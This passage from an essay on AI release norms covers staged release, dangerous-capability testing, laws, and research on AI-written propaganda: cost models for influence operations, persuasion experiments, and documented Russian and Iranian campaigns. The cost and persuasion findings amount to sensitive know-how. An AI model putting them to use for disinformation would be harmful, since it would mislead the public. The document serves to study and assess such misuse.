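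They proposed a review board. A developer would announce which models were available, and researchers would apply with a plan for a study and for managing its risks. At least three reviewers, including the developer, would assess each application. The developer would still make the final decision, but everyone would see if it had gone against the board's advice. Norms would then build up case by case, much as courts build up precedent. But developers had to volunteer for this scrutiny, and those with the most valuable models, who had the least reason to volunteer, went on making their own decisions.

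OpenAI, AI21 Labs and the Canadian company Cohere issued the first joint statement by developers in June 2022, 20 months after the workshop. OpenAI's *Best practices for deploying language models* (2022) recommended that providers ban harmful uses and enforce the ban, test their models and document the models' weaknesses, and publish what they learn about misuse. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft supplied statements of support. The advice was useful for running an API, but it did not cover the questions that had divided developers since GPT-2: who should get a model's weights, how long to wait before releasing them, and what test result should stop a release.

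Cottier predicted with 70% confidence that the leading developers would become more secretive. OpenAI soon did, leaving the model's size, training data and methods out of its 2023 report on GPT-4. Cottier had excluded leaks from his study because none seemed to have mattered so far. But in March 2023, someone posted the weights of Meta's next major model, LLaMA, online about a week after the company began offering them to approved researchers.

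The term "staged release" also became less precise. For GPT-2, it meant publishing the weights of smaller versions first. The essay *Staged release* points out that for models available only through an API, it can mean starting with a weaker version, with fewer users or with some features switched off. A company can claim to follow a norm this loose while doing very little. Partnership on AI (2024), a coalition of companies and non-profit groups, recommended internal testing and limited external releases in its guidance for developers, but called this an "emerging and less-explored guardrail".

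Developers have come closer to agreement on testing models for dangerous abilities before release. In its 2024 comment to the US government, OpenAI argued that developers should assess any model costing hundreds of millions of dollars for catastrophic risks, whether they planned to publish the weights or sell access. For open weights, the tests should cover the ways a malicious user could modify the model. OpenAI followed this approach before releasing gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, in August 2025. Its staff trained a copy to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and concluded that it stayed below the company's threshold for high risk.

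Anthropic returned to something like a staged release in April 2026. It gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws, only to selected organisations at first, so that they could repair important software before others had similar tools. Such a delay works only while competitors are behind or also hold back. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed ones. That is a shorter lead than the workshop expected, although the estimate measures how soon another developer reaches a similar score, not how soon someone copies a particular model.

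Some of what participants hoped to achieve through norms is now law. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce the risks of their most powerful models, which it presumes to be those trained with more than 10^25 operations. A 2025 California law requires large developers to publish their safety plans and to report on new models when they release them. Neither law requires government approval before release, and GPT-3 would fall far below both laws' thresholds for their strictest duties.

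One participant suggested laws requiring people to disclose when AI has written a text. The AI Act requires this only for text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, and it exempts text that a person has reviewed and for which someone takes editorial responsibility. A newspaper that takes this responsibility can print an article drafted by a model without a label if an editor has checked it.

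Another suggestion was to give universities more computing power, so that academics could do research to guide the use of these models. French public research agencies provided computing time worth more than $3 million to train BLOOM, which let academics help build a model of GPT-3's size. In the United States, the National Science Foundation began a pilot programme in 2024 that gives researchers access to computers and models, some of them donated by technology companies. Academics who rely on those donations still depend on companies whose products they may want to criticise.

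## Did the feared misuse happen, and was the caution justified?

Workshop participants discussed disinformation more than any other misuse, and they disagreed about how much GPT-3 would add to it. Tamkin and colleagues report that one participant doubted the risk was large, because photography and Photoshop had caused similar fears and already made the public wary. Human writers might also remain cheaper than machines. Others expected automation to cost far less than training and paying people. All the participants agreed that somebody should measure the costs.

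Looking further ahead, one participant suggested preparing for models that could write "highly persuasive" text on any topic. Another thought that GPT-3 or its successors might make disinformation impossible to recognise from its content, so that online platforms would have to rely on metadata, such as when and where an account posts from. Someone else wanted more use of cryptography to authenticate media. For example, a newspaper can digitally sign a photograph so that readers can check where it came from.

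### The cost of writing propaganda

In his 2022 study for Rethink Priorities, Cottier estimated that a propagandist could produce 150 million English words for about $240 by running the open-weight model BLOOM for a day. The same amount of text from GPT-3 cost about $4,000 through OpenAI's API. But the cheaper method required three months' work from a very able computer science graduate, so a small operation would have saved money by using the API. For a larger operation, with output equal to 1% of all tweets for a year, Cottier estimated about $160,000 for computing and $250,000 for labour.

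These figures are for raw text, and a propagandist may have to throw much of it away. Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, quoted the workshop's disagreement and tried to resolve it with a model that allows for this waste. Workers either write posts themselves or review a language model's drafts and approve the good ones, perhaps after a light edit. Each approved post then costs

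(w/(αL) + c)/p

where w is the hourly wage, L is the number of posts a person can write in an hour, α is how many times faster reviewing is than writing, c is the cost of generating a draft, and p is the share of drafts that are usable. A post that a person writes from scratch costs w/L.

Suppose a worker earns $6 an hour and writes 15 posts in that time, at 40 cents each. If reviewing a draft is five times as fast as writing one, each review costs 8 cents, and generating the draft adds a cent.

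| Share of drafts that are usable | Cost of each approved post |
|---|---|
| 75% | 12 cents |
| 50% | 18 cents |
| 25% | 36 cents |
| 20% | 45 cents |

The language model saves money here if a little more than a fifth of its drafts are usable. Musser ran the calculation with 10,000 random combinations of plausible values, taking wages and output mostly from reports on Russian propaganda outfits. The break-even point averaged 25%, with a 95% range of 12% to 51%. If three-quarters of the drafts were usable, a campaign of 10 million posts would save about $3 million, or roughly two-thirds of its writing costs, with a range of $430,000 to $9.4 million. The least certain value is the speed of reviewing, which Musser had to take from studies of programmers.

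The participants who expected automation to be cheaper were right about the cost of writing. But Musser points out that running a network of fake accounts often costs more than writing its posts, and a language model that only writes does not reduce that expense. The saving is also small for a government. Public contracts show that states paid private firms at least $60 million for influence operations between January 2019 and November 2020.

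Musser's model also helps to assess OpenAI's decision to keep GPT-3 behind an API. He assumed that a propagandist would lose between half an hour and two hours replacing a banned account. If no other language model were available, OpenAI would have to catch about one draft in 25 to make human writers cheaper again. If the propagandist could instead download a slightly worse model, with 70% of its drafts usable instead of 75%, monitoring could add at most about $740,000 to the cost of 10 million posts before switching became cheaper. Monitoring therefore lost much of its deterrent value once models like BLOOM were available.

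### Persuasion and detection

GPT-3 could already write persuasive propaganda at the time of the workshop. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) tested the original 2020 model on 8,221 American adults in December 2021. They took six articles, each on a different topic, from covert campaigns that investigators had traced to Russia or Iran. For each topic, they gave GPT-3 a sentence or two containing the article's main point and three unrelated propaganda articles to show the style, then had it write three versions. Each respondent read articles on two topics and gave an opinion on the other four without reading an article about them, which provided the baseline.

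| What respondents read on the topic | Share who agreed with the main claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.4% |
| GPT-3's articles | 43.5% |
| GPT-3's articles, without two that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3's articles from a better-written prompt | 46.4% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
| The best GPT-3 article on each topic, from the better prompt | 52.7% |

The last GPT-3 figure is inflated, because Goldstein and colleagues used the survey results to pick the best articles. A propagandist would have to guess which articles would work or pay to test them. Some of the claims were also obscure, such as the claim that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the US–Mexico border wall, so readers may not have had firm opinions about them.

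Later models can also be used to persuade people through conversation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. A conversation with GPT-4o changed opinions 41% more than a 200-word message it had written, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. A month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive set-up would move opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, but nearly 30% of its factual claims were inaccurate.

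A model with 8 billion parameters was at least as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o when a second model picked the most persuasive of 12 possible replies at each turn. The forecast of persuasive text on arbitrary topics has therefore largely come true, and even people who cannot afford the biggest models can produce such text.

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested whether models could get people to act. In two experiments with 14,779 participants, models urged people to sign real petitions. Signing was 12.8 percentage points higher in the first experiment and 19.7 points higher in the second than among people who had chatted about something neutral. The approaches that changed opinions most were not the ones that won most signatures, and the extra signatures came mainly from people who already sympathised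 with the cause. Participants in both the 2025 and 2026 studies were paid volunteers, whereas a propagandist would first have to get people to start such a conversation and stay in it.

*Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* describes an experiment by Spitale and colleagues in which 697 people could not tell GPT-3's tweets from those of real users. The forecast of undetectable text was correct for human readers, at least for short posts. Goldstein and colleagues recommend putting more effort into finding the fake accounts and websites that spread propaganda, which works whether a person or a model wrote the text. The participant who mentioned metadata had a similar idea. Cryptography would help with a narrower problem. A missing signature can expose a forged newspaper article, but the owners of a fake news site can sign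 everything they publish.

### Misuse in practice

OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), with Brundage as first author, reported that the company had stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3 through its API, for purposes that went well beyond propaganda. Some were promoting dubious medical products with spam, and others were role-playing racist fantasies. OpenAI's early risk assessments had given more prominence to influence operations than to either of these uses. The company had also limited the length of GPT-3's output because it expected propagandists to want long articles. In a pilot study, the limit had little effect on rule-breaking, and OpenAI came to think that short posts promoting misleading content could be the greater danger.

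In 2024, Clark wrote in *Import AI 375* that the most disruptive use of language models had probably been to churn out low-grade content for profit, and that OpenAI had not identified this use when it announced GPT-2. The workshop came closer, since one of its closing questions was whether profit-driven spam deserved more worry than state disinformation.

State propagandists did adopt the technology, and one case allows a before-and-after comparison. DC Weekly was a website that posed as an American news outlet until the BBC and researchers at Clemson University exposed it in December 2023 as part of a Russian influence operation. It copied stories from other outlets almost word for word until 20 September 2023, when it started using an OpenAI model to rewrite them with a political slant. It sometimes published the model's notes about its instructions by mistake. In *Generative propaganda*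 (2025), Wack, Ehrett and colleagues analysed 22,889 articles from the months before and after the change. After the change, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busier earlier period, and covered a wider range of topics. The researchers then showed 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine from both periods, and found no significant difference in how persuasive the articles were or how credible the site seemed.

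Wack and colleagues cannot rule out that something else changed at the site at the same time. It is also unclear how much the extra articles contributed to the site's main success, a false story that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people on social media, including members of Congress, repeated it. The operators had crafted such stories carefully, and the rewritten news mostly served to make the site look genuine. The case also shows the limits of OpenAI's control over access, since the site used the company's model for at least two months.

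OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes two more recent cases. In one, Russian operatives ran a fake research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), they used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to a superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them using it to create campaign material. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) reports that they also used it to forge supposedly leaked documents. But much of what the centre published was original research by local employees who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. In the other case, an Iranian group placed almost 100 articles under invented journalists' names.

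OpenAI grades influence operations from 1 to 6 by how far they spread, and the Russian one was the first it had disrupted at level 5. So an operation that OpenAI considered unusually successful relied heavily on human labour, as the workshop's sceptic might have expected. Other campaigns have done less well. A Russian effort to promote a supposed expert institute, described in OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), appears to have reached relatively small audiences.

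A campaign can reach many people without influencing them, and operatives who report to a superior have a reason to exaggerate their success. None of these studies measured whether a real campaign changed votes or opinions. *The fundamental rights risks of countering cognitive warfare with artificial intelligence*, a 2025 article, calls the evidence inconclusive and notes that most exposure to such content reinforces beliefs people already hold. That reinforcement may still matter, since the petition experiments had their largest effect on people who already agreed.

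### The argument over caution

Clark worked on the release of GPT-2, but his 2024 retrospective is mostly critical of it. He wrote that every misuse on OpenAI's list did happen, but mostly much later, with much better models, and so far with less serious results. He thinks he and his colleagues went wrong by imagining what "an evil OpenAI" would do with the model, when few organisations have OpenAI's skills. Misuse became common only when companies offered language models through simple websites that anyone could use.

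Clark also suspects that withholding GPT-2 led to more copies, because people wanted to prove OpenAI wrong. The Brown University replica gives this some support. But nobody knows how many copies would have appeared after an ordinary release, and the publicity alone may have inspired some of them.

His last argument is that the technology is getting cheaper too quickly for anyone to control. By his generous estimates, training a model like GPT-2 cost $100,000 in 2019 and $500 in 2024. This is a good argument against withholding a model forever, but a weaker one against a temporary delay like GPT-2's.

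OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) explains that the company used to expect artificial general intelligence to arrive in a sudden leap. That belief gave it reason to practise on weaker systems by treating them with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", as it says it did with GPT-2. OpenAI now expects gradual progress and favours what it calls iterative deployment, which means releasing each system, learning from how people use it, and applying the lessons to the next.

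Brundage, who had left OpenAI by then, objected publicly. *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) quotes his reply that OpenAI had released GPT-2 incrementally and shared lessons at each step, and that none of this depended on expecting a sudden leap. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* reports that Brundage also argued the caution made sense given what people knew at the time. He worried more that OpenAI was shifting the burden of proof, so that it would keep releasing models unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

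The 2019 announcement supports Brundage on the motive, since people can worry about fake news and spam without expecting a sudden leap to general intelligence. He is less convincing when he says the release was fully consistent with iterative deployment, because OpenAI didn't adopt the staged plan until three months after the announcement.

Little misuse of GPT-2 was observed in 2019, which could mean that the model was harmless or that withholding it worked. Anyone has been able to download the full model since November 2019, so if it had been dangerous, misuse should have risen after that. Clark's account suggests that serious misuse came mostly with later models, so GPT-2 was probably too weak to do much harm and the delay probably prevented little. Some doubt remains because the most capable propagandists are also the hardest to observe.

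GPT-3 is a harder case because OpenAI never gave up control of it. People did try to misuse the model, and OpenAI stopped hundreds of actors from doing so. OpenAI believes its approach reduced harm compared with a more hands-off one, but its 2022 account gives no figures that would let outsiders check. Some of those it banned may have opened new accounts or, later, moved to open-weight models.

A precaution can also be reasonable even if the danger turns out to be small. If OpenAI had correctly put the chance of serious misuse of GPT-2 at one in ten, nothing serious would have happened nine times out of ten, even with an immediate release. A year without serious misuse is therefore weak evidence that the estimate was too high. A fairer test is whether OpenAI had good grounds for its fears in 2019. Clark thinks it did too few experiments to support them. For example, it had tested whether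 readers believed GPT-2's news articles, but had no experiment on impersonation. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, warns against remembering the episode only as one in which OpenAI looked silly. He argues that people who do not work out exactly why the decision was a mistake will respond too late to a real danger.

The unexpected misuse of GPT-3 is good evidence for iterative deployment, since OpenAI learned how common medical spam was by watching what customers did. Robert Trager of the University of Oxford told Nolan that the method works best when each release differs only slightly from the last, which may not be true of OpenAI's future systems. The method also works only if the developer can act on what it learns. OpenAI could because it had kept GPT-3's weights, so its experience supports supervised access much more than publishing a model outright.
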